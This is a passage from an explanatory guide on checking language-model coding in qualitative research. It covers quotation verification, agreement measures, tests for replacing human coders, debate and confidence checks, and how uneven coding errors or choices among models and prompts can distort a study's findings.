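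In Bakharia and colleagues' process, a model analyses one transcript at a time and returns themes with quotations, and a program looks for each quotation in the source before the themes from different transcripts are combined. The researcher can then trace a theme to its quotations and their exact locations in the transcripts. The system in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* limits the model to interpretation, such as naming and explaining codes. Ordinary software keeps the links between interview segments, codes and themes, so the model cannot lose or invent a link.

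OpenNovelty automatically withdraws a model's finding that an idea is not new if the program cannot verify its quotations. A qualitative coding tool could likewise withdraw any code whose quotation fails the search, and list it for a person to restore or delete.

Records that the model writes itself are weaker. Nyaaba and colleagues asked the model for the exact sentence behind each code and its page number, but the model generated both, so either could be wrong. Their later tool also required codes to be traceable to the text and checked how much of the transcript they covered. It was a customised GPT guided by instructions, so the model probably did much of this checking itself and could make mistakes there too.

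ATLAS.ti, MAXQDA and NVivo, the main commercial packages, now offer summaries and suggested codes from language models. According to the QualAnalyzer paper, these features mostly help researchers develop codes from the data, and offer little support for refining a prompt or checking its reliability across a dataset. Coded passages stored by their position in the transcript are safe from misquotation, but quotations in a generated summary are not, unless the software links them to the transcript. Researchers can check for a link by clicking on the quotation. If the passage doesn't open, they need to search the transcript for the quotation, as they would for one from a chatbot.

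### What a text search cannot find

A search can confirm that a participant said the words, but not that they support the finding. In the clinical test, the judging model found 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 whose quotations were valid but did not fully support them. Of these claims, 347 added something that the quotation did not cover, 40 overstated the strength of a recommendation, and 9 extended a statement to a wider group of people, as the invented theme "Patients have lost faith in nurses" does.

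A second model can help look for such gaps. Two of the researchers judged 70 claims without seeing the model's verdicts, and the model agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81 with the model, and 0.85 between the two researchers). But the claims were about written medical guidelines. It is usually harder to judge whether a hesitant remark supports a theme, and the answer may depend on the researcher's interpretation.

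Quotations also lose their context when a model extracts them from a conversation. In the study by Parkington and colleagues, GPT-4o's excerpts averaged 18 to 22 words and included little of what the interviewer had said. A reader who sees them in a table cannot tell whether the participant raised a subject or just agreed with a leading question. The table should therefore include the lines before and after each quotation.

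A program can give some warning that quotations are unrepresentative. Once it has matched each quotation to a line, it can count how many come from each participant and each part of a transcript. Such a count would have shown that Copilot relied on the opening pages. But an even spread does not prove that the quotations are typical, since a model could choose the most dramatic remark from every interview.

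Evidence that the model left out is the hardest problem to catch, because there is no quotation to search for. Some is lost during coding, as in Parkington and colleagues' study, and some later in the analysis. When Bakharia and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to merge similar themes, both left out about a third, and the team switched to a statistical method for grouping the themes. A program can catch this loss by comparing the lists before and after merging. It can also list every line without a code, but a person has to read those lines to see whether they contradict the findings.

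## How can wrong codes be caught when human coders disagree?

A text search cannot settle whether line 4 of the invented interview should get DISTRUST as well as FAMILY HELP. Researchers can rely only on the judgement of people who know the codebook, and those people often disagree.

The standard check is to compare the model's codes with human codes on a reference sample. Researchers draw passages at random, and at least two people code them independently with the same codebook. The coders should not see the model's codes first, and the sample should exclude passages used to improve the prompt. Two coders are needed because the model's score means little until the team knows how well people agree on the same passages. Nakamura and colleagues advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, since its disagreements may come from its own weakness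 rather than from hard passages.

Human coders also depart from the written codebook, which explained much of the assistant Muse's apparent over-coding. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* attributes 74% of the codes that Muse seemed to miss in the Reddit posts to the same cause. Disagreement also rose slightly over the last fifth of the documents, perhaps because the coders were getting tired. Coding the sample in random order at least keeps such drift from affecting one group of participants more than another.

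### Four measures and what they hide

Suppose a person and a model each decide whether CONTACT applies to 200 passages. Each applies it to 20 passages, and 12 passages are in both sets.

| | Model applies CONTACT | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Person applies CONTACT | 12 | 8 |
| Person does not | 8 | 172 |

Percentage agreement is the share of passages on which the two made the same decision: (12 + 172) / 200, or 92%.

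Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses the code. Here each coder applies it to 10% of passages. By chance, both would apply it to 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would withhold it from 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites one guide that calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and another that calls only values of 0.80 and above strong.

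Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The two coders differ on 8% of passages, and two decisions drawn at random from all 400 would differ about 18% of the time, so alpha is also about 0.56. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with three or more coders, missing codes and ordered scales.

Jaccard similarity leaves out the passages that neither coder marked. Both coders applied CONTACT to 12 of the 28 passages where at least one of them used it, so the similarity is 12/28, or 0.43. When a passage can have several codes, researchers usually compare the coders' two sets of codes for each passage and average the results. If one coder gives line 4 FAMILY HELP and the other gives it FAMILY HELP and DISTRUST, they share one code out of two, so the similarity for that line is 0.5.

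The next table keeps the person's 20 passages fixed and changes what the model does.

| Model's use of CONTACT | Agreement | Kappa | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passages, 12 of them the person's | 92% | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 36 passages, including all of the person's | 92% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 4 passages, all of them the person's | 92% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| None | 90% | 0 | 0 |

Percentage agreement can be high for a rare code even when the model misses every instance, so a model that never applies CONTACT scores 90%. Kappa and Jaccard give that model low scores, but they don't show whether a model over-codes or under-codes. To see that, report the share of the person's codes that the model found and the share of the model's codes that the person also applied. The over-coding model found all 20 of the person's codes, but the person applied only 20 of the model's 36. The under-coding model found 4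 of the person's 20 codes, and the person also applied all 4 of the model's codes.

Kappa also depends on how common the code is, so it is risky to compare kappas across codes. If each coder had applied CONTACT to 100 passages, with 92 in common, there would still be 16 disagreements, but kappa would be 0.84. Alpha behaves the same way. In four of the 14 tasks that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha stayed below 0.45 although the human coders agreed on more than 85% of texts. With only 100 texts, changing one label could shift alpha a lot. Jaccard does not correct for chance agreement, and it counts a closely related code as a complete miss.

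Real projects show the same gaps between measures. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026), GPT-4o decided whether each of 49 codes applied to each of 48 remarks by medical students, a total of 2,352 decisions. Its agreement with the human codes averaged 96% and its kappa 0.71. But in 2,173 decisions, neither the model nor the human coders applied the code. Both applied it in 94, the model alone in 57 and the human coders alone in 28. The human coders had therefore not applied the code in 38% of the cases where the model did. A model that left every remark uncoded would have agreed with them about 95% of the time.

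### A blind comparison by an outside expert

When human coders agree only moderately, a model that differs from them may be coding badly or coding differently but well. None of the four measures can distinguish the two. Alex Liu and colleagues at the University of Washington and the company Colleague AI tried to do so in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, published in July 2026.

The data were 2,560 messages that school teachers had sent to an AI platform. The codebook had 72 codes for what teachers wanted from the AI, and a message could have several codes or none. Three people with backgrounds in education coded the messages after three rounds of joint practice. Five models coded the same messages with the same codebook, including definitions the human coders had written.

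The models did badly on the usual measure, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.30 between a model and a person, compared with 0.52 between two people on the roughly 285 messages that all three had coded. Part of that gap may be due to the human coders' joint practice, when they discussed borderline cases and may have settled points that were not in the written definitions.

The researchers then asked an expert who had taken no part in the coding to judge the codes. The expert had a doctorate in education and school teaching experience. For each message, the expert saw two sets of codes in random order, without knowing where either came from, and chose the better set, both or neither. Of the 855 comparisons, 555 were between a person's codes and a model's, 210 were between two models' codes and 85 were between two people's codes. The other five covered rare codes.

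The expert made a clear choice in 515 of the 555 comparisons between a person and a model, preferring the human codes in 265 (51.5%) and the model's codes in 250. If the expert had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear more than half the time (p = 0.537). The 95% confidence interval for the human share runs from 47.0% to 55.9%, which rules out a strong overall preference for human coding but not a mild one.

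An average over five models hides large differences between them.

| Model | Jaccard with human coders | Share of clear choices won against human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost significantly more often than they won. The leads of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could be due to chance, because each model had only about 100 clear choices. GPT-4o also left 40.7% of messages without a code, compared with 2.2% for the human coders, and an expert will rarely prefer no codes for a message with obvious content.

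The table qualifies the paper's title, because the three models that agreed most with people also won the most comparisons. Agreement was therefore a fair way to tell which models were better, but a poor way to tell whether a model was worse than a person.

Liu and colleagues also ranked all eight coders with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a score so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. Claude Opus 4.8 came first, just ahead of the best human coder. It would beat that person about 52% of the time and GPT-4o, which came last, about 71% of the time. The choice of model mattered more than the choice between a model and a person.

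### Codes on which people or models did better

Liu and colleagues looked at the codes that appeared in only one of the two sets and counted how often the expert agreed with the source that had applied them.

| Code | When a person applied it | When a model applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered Scaffolding | 86% | 27% |
| Generate Summative Assessments | 75% | 21% |
| Multimedia Use for Instruction | 71% | 35% |
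| Inquiry and Deep Questions | 23% | 65% |
| Research and Source Analysis | 33% | 62% |
| English Language Arts Skills Development | 30% | 61% |

Human coders did better on codes that depend on an unstated purpose. To apply Tiered Scaffolding, for example, a coder must infer that the teacher wants support at different levels for different pupils. Models did better on some codes that the human coders used too rarely. On English Language Arts Skills Development, the human coders agreed with each other fairly well (0.48), but the expert thought they had missed cases that the models caught. With an ordinary reference sample, those cases would have been counted as errors by the models.

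The researchers grouped 49 of the 72 codes by how much human work they needed. They considered six codes ready for a model with little or no review, 16 suitable for a model with review of uncertain cases, 12 better coded by models than by people, and 15 in need of a human coder.

These lists are much less certain than the overall result. The median code had only 18 contested comparisons, so some codes will seem to favour one side by luck. The expert also chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could gain or lose credit because of the others in its set. Most importantly, there was only one expert, so nobody can measure how much of the result is personal taste. A second expert might have sided with the human coders on English Language Arts Skills Development. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their findings show that agreement and quality can diverge, not that human coding is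 systematically wrong. Having two or three experts judge the same pairs would make the method much stronger.

### Could a model replace one of the coders?

A reference sample can also answer the narrower question of whether the model agrees with a group of coders as well as the coders agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this. The test needs a set of passages, usually 50 to 100, that the same three or more people have coded.

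The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one person, and compare both that person's code and the model's code with the codes of everyone else, passage by passage.
2. Calculate the share of passages on which the model matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the lower cost of a model, and the researchers set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.1 for crowd workers.
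4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the people.

A model can pass the test and still be a worse coder than the person it was compared with. Suppose the model and the person left out tie on 70 of 100 passages, the model does better on 12 and the person does better on 18. The model does at least as well as the person on a share of 0.82 of the passages, and the person does at least as well as the model on 0.88, so the model is slightly worse. It passes clearly with a margin of 0.2 (p about 0.006) but fails with a margin of 0.1 (p about 0.23).

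A model can pass the test on a rare code without ever applying it. Suppose three experts all apply CONTACT to the same 20 of 200 passages, and a model never applies it. The model ties with each expert on 180 passages and loses on 20, so it trails each by 0.1. At a margin of 0.2, it passes against all three. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for unbalanced data, which researchers should use when they test one rare code at a time.

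They tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompting method, but the results varied a lot within datasets. Every model passed on colour and struggled with shape when describing skin lesions from images. When rating the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but all of them failed on four of the ten aspects. Qualitative researchers should likewise test each code separately where they have enough passages.

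Models tend to fail the test when human coders disagree, because it is hard to tell who is closest to a group with no common view. Calderon and colleagues see this as a useful warning about the codebook or the coders.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer test by some of the same researchers, does not need the same people to code every passage. It repeatedly draws a sample of passages, takes three human codes for each, replaces one of the three with the model's code, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than a tenth in at least 95% of the draws. If the human coders have an alpha of 0.60, for example, it may fall to about 0.56. A model that never applied CONTACT would fail, because alpha takes into account how rare a code is.

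Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). The figure rose to 95 (47%) when they counted each model's best prompting method. This second figure is probably slightly too high, since a model that gets several attempts on the same passages is more likely to pass by luck. For models that passed with 300 passages, about 100 were often enough.

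On one image dataset, the researchers could check the test against known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Emotive rhetoric, the code on which Nakamura and colleagues' coders agreed least, would not meet the 0.2 threshold.

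Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with the human coders, because both treat the group's judgement as the standard. They can also reject a good model for disagreeing with the group. If three people under-code English Language Arts Skills Development in the same way, a model that agrees with Liu and colleagues' expert will differ from all three.

### Why consistent codes can still be wrong

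Running the same model twice shows how much of its output is random, without needing human coders. Liu and colleagues ran four of their models twice, and the two runs agreed with a kappa between 0.87 and 0.995. The same models had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.3 with the human coders.

Rerunning a model can only reveal errors that change from one run to the next. If a model codes "I would ring it" as a phone call because it overlooks the rule that excludes imagined calls, it will probably make the same mistake each time it is run, even five times, so comparing the runs would not reveal the error.

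In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o-mini separately code the same material from four datasets, from classroom dialogue to European court cases. The copies' agreement with each other was above 0.85 for every code, but their F1 scores against the human codes ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. A researcher who looked only at the agreement between the copies could not have told the worst code from the best.

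Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found an even clearer case in *Reliability without Validity*, where they asked 21 models to choose the better of two answers. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts each time, with a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95. But Qwen saw every pair in both orders and still chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time, so its consistency came partly from position bias.

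Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, can also make it look more dependable. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0, but as few as 70% at 1. The lower setting reduces variation but doesn't give the model a better understanding of the code.

Some researchers nevertheless use repeated runs as their main evidence. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports moderate to substantial agreement among five runs of GPT models that labelled distorted thinking, and presents this as evidence that several runs can produce reliable labels. That is fair if "reliable" has its technical meaning of getting the same result on repeated trials. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes that kind of reliability as a prerequisite for validity, but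 labels can be reliable without being valid.

Rewording the prompt is a stricter test than rerunning the same one, because it reveals codes that depend on accidental features of the wording. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) recommends coding with several prompts that mean the same thing and taking the majority answer, but warns that this answer can be persistently biased when the model itself is at fault. For most of the models that Nakamura and colleagues tested, small changes to the prompt altered more codes on texts the human coders disagreed about. A passage whose code changes from run to run is therefore a good one to give to a person.

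### Asking several models

A majority vote among several models would correct most of their mistakes if those mistakes were independent, but different models often make the same ones. If nine independent coders were each right about two thirds of the time, their majority vote would be right about 85% of the time, and almost certainly right when it was unanimous.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation. For nine models it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more similar models could not raise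 the number above about 2.6.

The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 67.5% for the average one. On two similar datasets, the majority vote was less accurate than the best model by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem in legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

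Voting does protect a researcher from picking a weak model. The researchers in these comparisons could identify the best model only because they had correct answers to score it against, which a qualitative team without a reference sample lacks. But a team that has a reference sample can use it to choose the best model, and will probably gain more from that than from a vote.

Agreement among models is better used to decide what people should read. In Liu and colleagues' study, when only one of the five models applied a code, the human coders had also applied it in 12% of cases. That share rose to 31% when three models applied the code and 63% when all five did. The human codes are an imperfect standard, as the expert's choices showed. Nakamura and colleagues found a similar pattern. On their more reliable tasks, two models drawn at random disagreed on about 8% of the texts on which the human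 coders were unanimous and 25% of the texts on which the coders were split.

Reading only the passages on which models disagree would miss the errors they share. It would miss the 29 unanimous mistakes Kohli reports, and the 32% of human codes that none of Liu and colleagues' five models applied. Any such review also needs a random sample of the passages on which all the models agree.

### Letting models debate

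Human coders often settle differences by talking, and several teams have had models do the same. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* compared single models with pairs that discussed their codes, with a third agent deciding when the pair could not agree. Conrad Borchers and colleagues tested six open models on tutoring transcripts, using eight codes, and analysed 77,273 decisions. The two methods differed significantly in 70 of 432 comparisons, and the single model did better in 65 of those. The pairs did better in the other five, which all involved the same code and the same model.

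The result is strong evidence against using debate routinely with small models, but the study measured percentage agreement, which has the weakness described above. Seven of the eight codes applied to fewer than 10% of utterances.

At those frequencies, a coder that applied no codes would have agreed with the human codes on about 92% of decisions. None of the six models reached that figure, with or without debate. Differences on the rare codes, which matter most to a qualitative study, may therefore have had little effect on the scores.

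Kim and Mitchell studied when discussion helps by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini debate each conflicting case for up to three rounds, write new coding rules from the debates and then code everything again. Accuracy improved more when the copies had marked many passages as undecidable beforehand. The second coding was also more accurate after long debates that often ended without agreement, perhaps because borderline cases showed the limits of a code. These associations were small and do not prove that the debates caused the improvement, but they suggest that the debates are worth reading for gaps in the codebook, even if the final vote is not very useful.

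### Self-checks and confidence scores

A cheaper method is to ask a model to review its own code and keep or revise it. Ahtisham and colleagues tried this on 1,881 utterances by mathematics tutors, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet. Self-checking nearly doubled kappa compared with a single pass. Checking by a different model raised kappa by 37% on average, but some pairs of models did worse than a single pass.

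The gains may partly reflect how the reference was made. One researcher and Gemini first coded all the utterances and disagreed on 501. An outside reviewer, who did not know which labels were Gemini's, chose Gemini's in 53% of these cases. No third person reviewed the 1,380 labels on which Gemini and the researcher agreed, so any mistake they shared counted as correct. The reference therefore probably matches Gemini's coding more closely than a purely human one would. A team can test whether self-checking helps its own project by coding the reference sample with and without it.

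Many researchers also ask the model how confident it is and send the doubtful codes to a person. In Liu and colleagues' study, people agreed with 66% of the codes that models gave a confidence score of 0.9 or more, and with 29% of those scored below 0.7. The usefulness of the scores depended heavily on the model. For Claude Opus 4.8, agreement rose steadily from 17% in the lowest band to 83% in the highest. GPT-4o never reported more than 0.9, so a rule that accepted only higher scores would have sent all of its codes to a person. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave more than nine in ten of its codes a score of at least 0.7, and its scores between 0.5 and 0.9 carried little information.

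Researchers therefore have to use the reference sample to set a separate confidence threshold for each model. A threshold can't catch codes that a model leaves out, because the model reports confidence only in the codes it applies. Casanova and colleagues also found with toxic comments that models can report high confidence while using the wrong definition.

### A model as judge

One model can also score another's work. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, using interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five models each wrote a one-sentence interpretation of each of 712 excerpts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences. Four trained people rated a sample of 60 sentences, with three ratings for each.

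The judge's scores followed the broad pattern of the human ratings when the researchers compared whole models, although the sizes of the scores differed a lot. Its coherence scores came closest to the human ratings. Its faithfulness and correctness scores were often wrong on individual excerpts, especially where the speaker's meaning was not literal. Han and colleagues conclude that a judge can help screen out weak models but cannot replace human judgement. Even the comparison of models is tentative, because people rated only 12 sentences from each.

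A model judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on one set of questions and 20th on another. Before using a model judge, a team should therefore compare its verdicts with human verdicts on the team's own passages.

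## How far can coding errors change a study's findings?

Coding errors can create a false difference between two groups of participants even when a model codes 89% of passages correctly. This happens when the model makes more mistakes with one group than with the other.

### A gap that the model created

Suppose a study compares patients from two clinics, with 500 passages from each. The code DISTRUST belongs on 30% of the passages from each clinic. At clinic A, the interviewer asked about trust directly, so patients tend to state their doubts outright, and the model finds 90% of these passages. At clinic B, patients tend to hint, and the model finds only 60%. At both clinics, the model also wrongly applies the code to 5% of the passages that express no distrust.

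| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that express distrust | 150 | 150 |
| Of these, passages the model finds | 135 | 90 |
| Other passages the model codes by mistake | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Share of passages the model reports | 30.5% | 21.5% |

The model's coding produces a gap of 9 percentage points between two identical groups. The gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from sample to sample, is 2.8 points, so an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.001. If a team repeated the study many times with this model, it would find a "significant" gap about nine times in ten.

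The usual checks would not reveal a problem. The model codes 890 of the 1,000 passages correctly, and its kappa against the true codes is 0.73. If it had found 75% of the distrustful passages in both groups, its accuracy would still be 89%, but it would code 26% of each group's passages as distrustful, and there would be no gap between them. The two cases differ only in how the errors are spread between the groups.

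Uneven errors can also hide a real difference. If patients at clinic B expressed distrust in 46% of passages, the model would code about 30.5% of passages as distrust at both clinics. More data would not correct these errors. With 5,000 passages per group, the false gap would still be 9 points, but its standard error would fall below 1 point, making the result look even more certain.

Errors that occur at the same rate in each group do less damage, though they usually shrink real differences. If a model finds 75% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest in both groups, a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 14.

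In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) used a simulation to compare the two kinds of error. They imagined a coder looking for bad reactions to a new antibiotic in 10,000 patients' notes, and set the drug's true effect at 1.0 on the scale of a logistic regression.

| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% in the comparison group | 93.6% | 0.37 |
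| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% in the comparison group | 93.8% | 1.43 |

In a simulation by Yang and Wang, the least accurate of three coders came closest to the truth about a drug's safety. The other two had almost the same accuracy as each other, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose the error patterns to show that uneven errors can distort findings in this way, so the simulation isn't evidence of how often real models make such errors.

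### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) provides the best evidence from interviews. It analyzes 2,407 open-ended interviews with Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, and with local Bangladeshi residents, about parents' hopes for their eldest child. The interviews were in Bengali or Rohingya, and the team worked with machine translations into English. Interviews averaged about 13 questions, and answers averaged only 14 words.

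Trained sociologists had developed a codebook from a close reading and used it to code 789 of the interviews. The team used 19 of these codes, which drew some fine distinctions. For example, a wish that the child become a doctor counted as an ambition, while a wish that the child live with dignity counted as an aspiration.

The team tested ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and two 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Each model received one question and answer at a time, with instructions for a single code and four worked examples that included the reasoning. For comparison, the team used a method they call iQual, which trains a small conventional classifier for each code on the sociologists' coding.

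ChatGPT agreed with the sociologists on 90.9% of decisions and iQual agreed on 96.9%, but their average F1 scores were 0.41 and 0.54. The two Llama models scored below 0.30. All three language models applied most of the 19 codes too often, some codes more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT found them about 3 times as often. A researcher who relied on ChatGPT would have concluded that these parents' hopes were much more secular than they were.

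To find out whether the errors depended on the speaker, the team ran a regression for each code, with the model's errors as the outcome and the family's characteristics as predictors. These included refugee status, the parent's age, sex and education, the age and sex of the eldest child, income, assets and past trauma. The errors were related to these characteristics in only one of the 19 codes for iQual, but in many for the language models.

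The findings on low educational ambition differed between the sociologists' codes and ChatGPT's. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low ambition significantly more often than their hosts. In ChatGPT's codes, the difference was in the opposite direction and was not significant. ChatGPT's codes also suggested that parents had significantly lower ambitions for sons, which the sociologists' codes did not support.

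Ashwin and colleagues recommend that experts closely read and code part of the data in any such project, because nobody can detect this bias without good human codes. They argue that a team should probably then use those codes to train small classifiers instead of having a language model code the rest. In the journal version, published in May 2025, they keep the finding but say only that training classifiers "may be preferable".

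The softer wording seems right. The team judged iQual against codes from the same sociologists whose coding it had learned from, so any blind spot they had would not have counted against it. The language models are also several generations old, and they had to code very short answers in machine translation. Newer models would probably over-code less, but greater accuracy does not guarantee that the remaining errors are evenly spread. Researchers can easily repeat the team's regression with any model, using only a hand-coded sample and basic information about each speaker.

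### One study, several models

If different models make different errors, the choice of model can change a result. Yang and Wang tested this on a trial of reading lessons for 5,494 pupils in 30 American primary schools. Human raters had scored the pupils' essays, and the original study found that the lessons improved writing on social studies, with an effect size of 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight models score the same essays and reran the same analysis.

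All eight models found a significant improvement, but their estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Random scoring errors tend to shrink an effect, which may explain why every estimate was below the original. The differences between the models are harder to explain this way. Gpt-oss-120B agreed best with the human scores but gave a fairly modest estimate, while Gemma-3-27B agreed less closely but came nearest to the original result. Choosing the model with the highest agreement would therefore not have given the closest estimate.

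In Yang and Wang's other case, the result depended on which model they used. An earlier study had found that economic coverage on Russian state television tended to credit officials with good news. Yang and Wang reproduced this result with some models, but with others, officials appeared more likely to be blamed for bad news, which is close to the opposite conclusion.

### Thirty-seven tasks and 2,361 hypotheses

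Two cases are too few to show how common such changes are. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured this across 37 coding tasks from 21 published datasets, which included tweets, news articles, party manifestos and open survey answers. They had 18 models, ranging from Llama with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, code the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

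The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human codes and once with each set of model codes, and counted a conclusion as wrong when the model codes led to a different result from the human codes. The name "LLM hacking" comes from p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

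The table gives the error rates for the best and the worst model, and for labels assigned at random.

| Error | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False difference (Type I): significant with the model's codes only | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed difference (Type II): significant with the human codes only | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reversed difference (Type S): significant with both, in opposite directions | 4% | 16% | 4% |
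| Combined risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The study's headline result is that the best models lead to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time. This combined risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human codes. Even when a model's codes led to the right conclusion, the size of the difference was off (a Type M error), by an average of 41% for GPT-4o and 77% for the smallest Llama. Only 2.7% of GPT-4o's correct findings were within 10% of the size found with the human codes.

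Larger models missed and reversed fewer differences between groups, but they did not create fewer false ones. GPT-4o and the smallest Llama both created false differences in about 26% of cases, three times as often as random labels did. Random errors rarely create a difference because they affect both groups alike. The models' much higher rate suggests that their errors affected one group more than the other.

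The risk of a wrong conclusion depended heavily on the task. It was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some models on political ideology and on how a text frames an issue. Even accurate coding could mislead. For sorting essays by whether they mentioned being a housewife, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Models that passed the test by Calderon and colleagues for replacing a human coder could also lead to wrong conclusions.

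Baumann and colleagues also looked for what predicts a wrong conclusion. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates near 70% around a p-value of 0.05. All the predictors together explained only about 15% of the variation, and prompt design accounted for less than 1% of that explained part. The prompt figure may understate how much wording matters, because it covers only whether the prompt contained examples and how detailed it was. It leaves out any benefit a better prompt brings by raising accuracy, which the analysis counted separately.

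Rewording a prompt can still change an individual result, and a researcher could exploit this. By choosing among the 18 models and a handful of prompts, the team could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed. They could also hide 98% of the real differences and reverse 68% of them. Even with only the seven best models, they could produce a false difference about 70% of the time. A reader of the published paper would see only one reasonable model and one reasonable prompt. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers register their analysis in advance and run it on the next model released, which they cannot have tried beforehand.

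### Doubts about the 31% figure

In a blog post, *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card is convinced by the study's main result, that different models and prompts lead to widely varying estimates, but questions how much the error rates mean.

The study treats human codes as the truth, although a good model may sometimes be right where crowd workers or students are wrong. Baumann and colleagues tried to limit this problem by removing texts on which the human coders disagreed. This made the reference codes cleaner, but it also weakened their finding that human agreement on a task does not predict the risk. On many tasks, the remaining texts had perfect agreement by construction, so agreement could hardly vary.

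Card also objects to the hypotheses. Only 48% used information from the original datasets, such as an author's sex. The rest came from splitting the texts automatically, for example by whether they contained a certain word. That word can also influence the model's codes, so errors may be more uneven between these groups than in the comparisons researchers usually make. But interview studies do sometimes compare passages that mention a subject with passages that don't, and the warning applies fully to those studies.

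A random split would have been a cleaner test. If a program divides the texts at random, there is no true difference between the halves, and any coder should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. The team included such a split among its hypotheses, but Card thinks they made too little use of it. The other hypotheses in the "no difference" group are there because the human codes gave no significant result, and more data would probably have revealed real differences for some of them.

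The sharp rise in errors near a p-value of 0.05 comes mostly from using 0.05 as a cutoff. If the human codes give 0.04 and the model's codes give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count this as a missed difference, although the two estimates of the difference may be almost identical.

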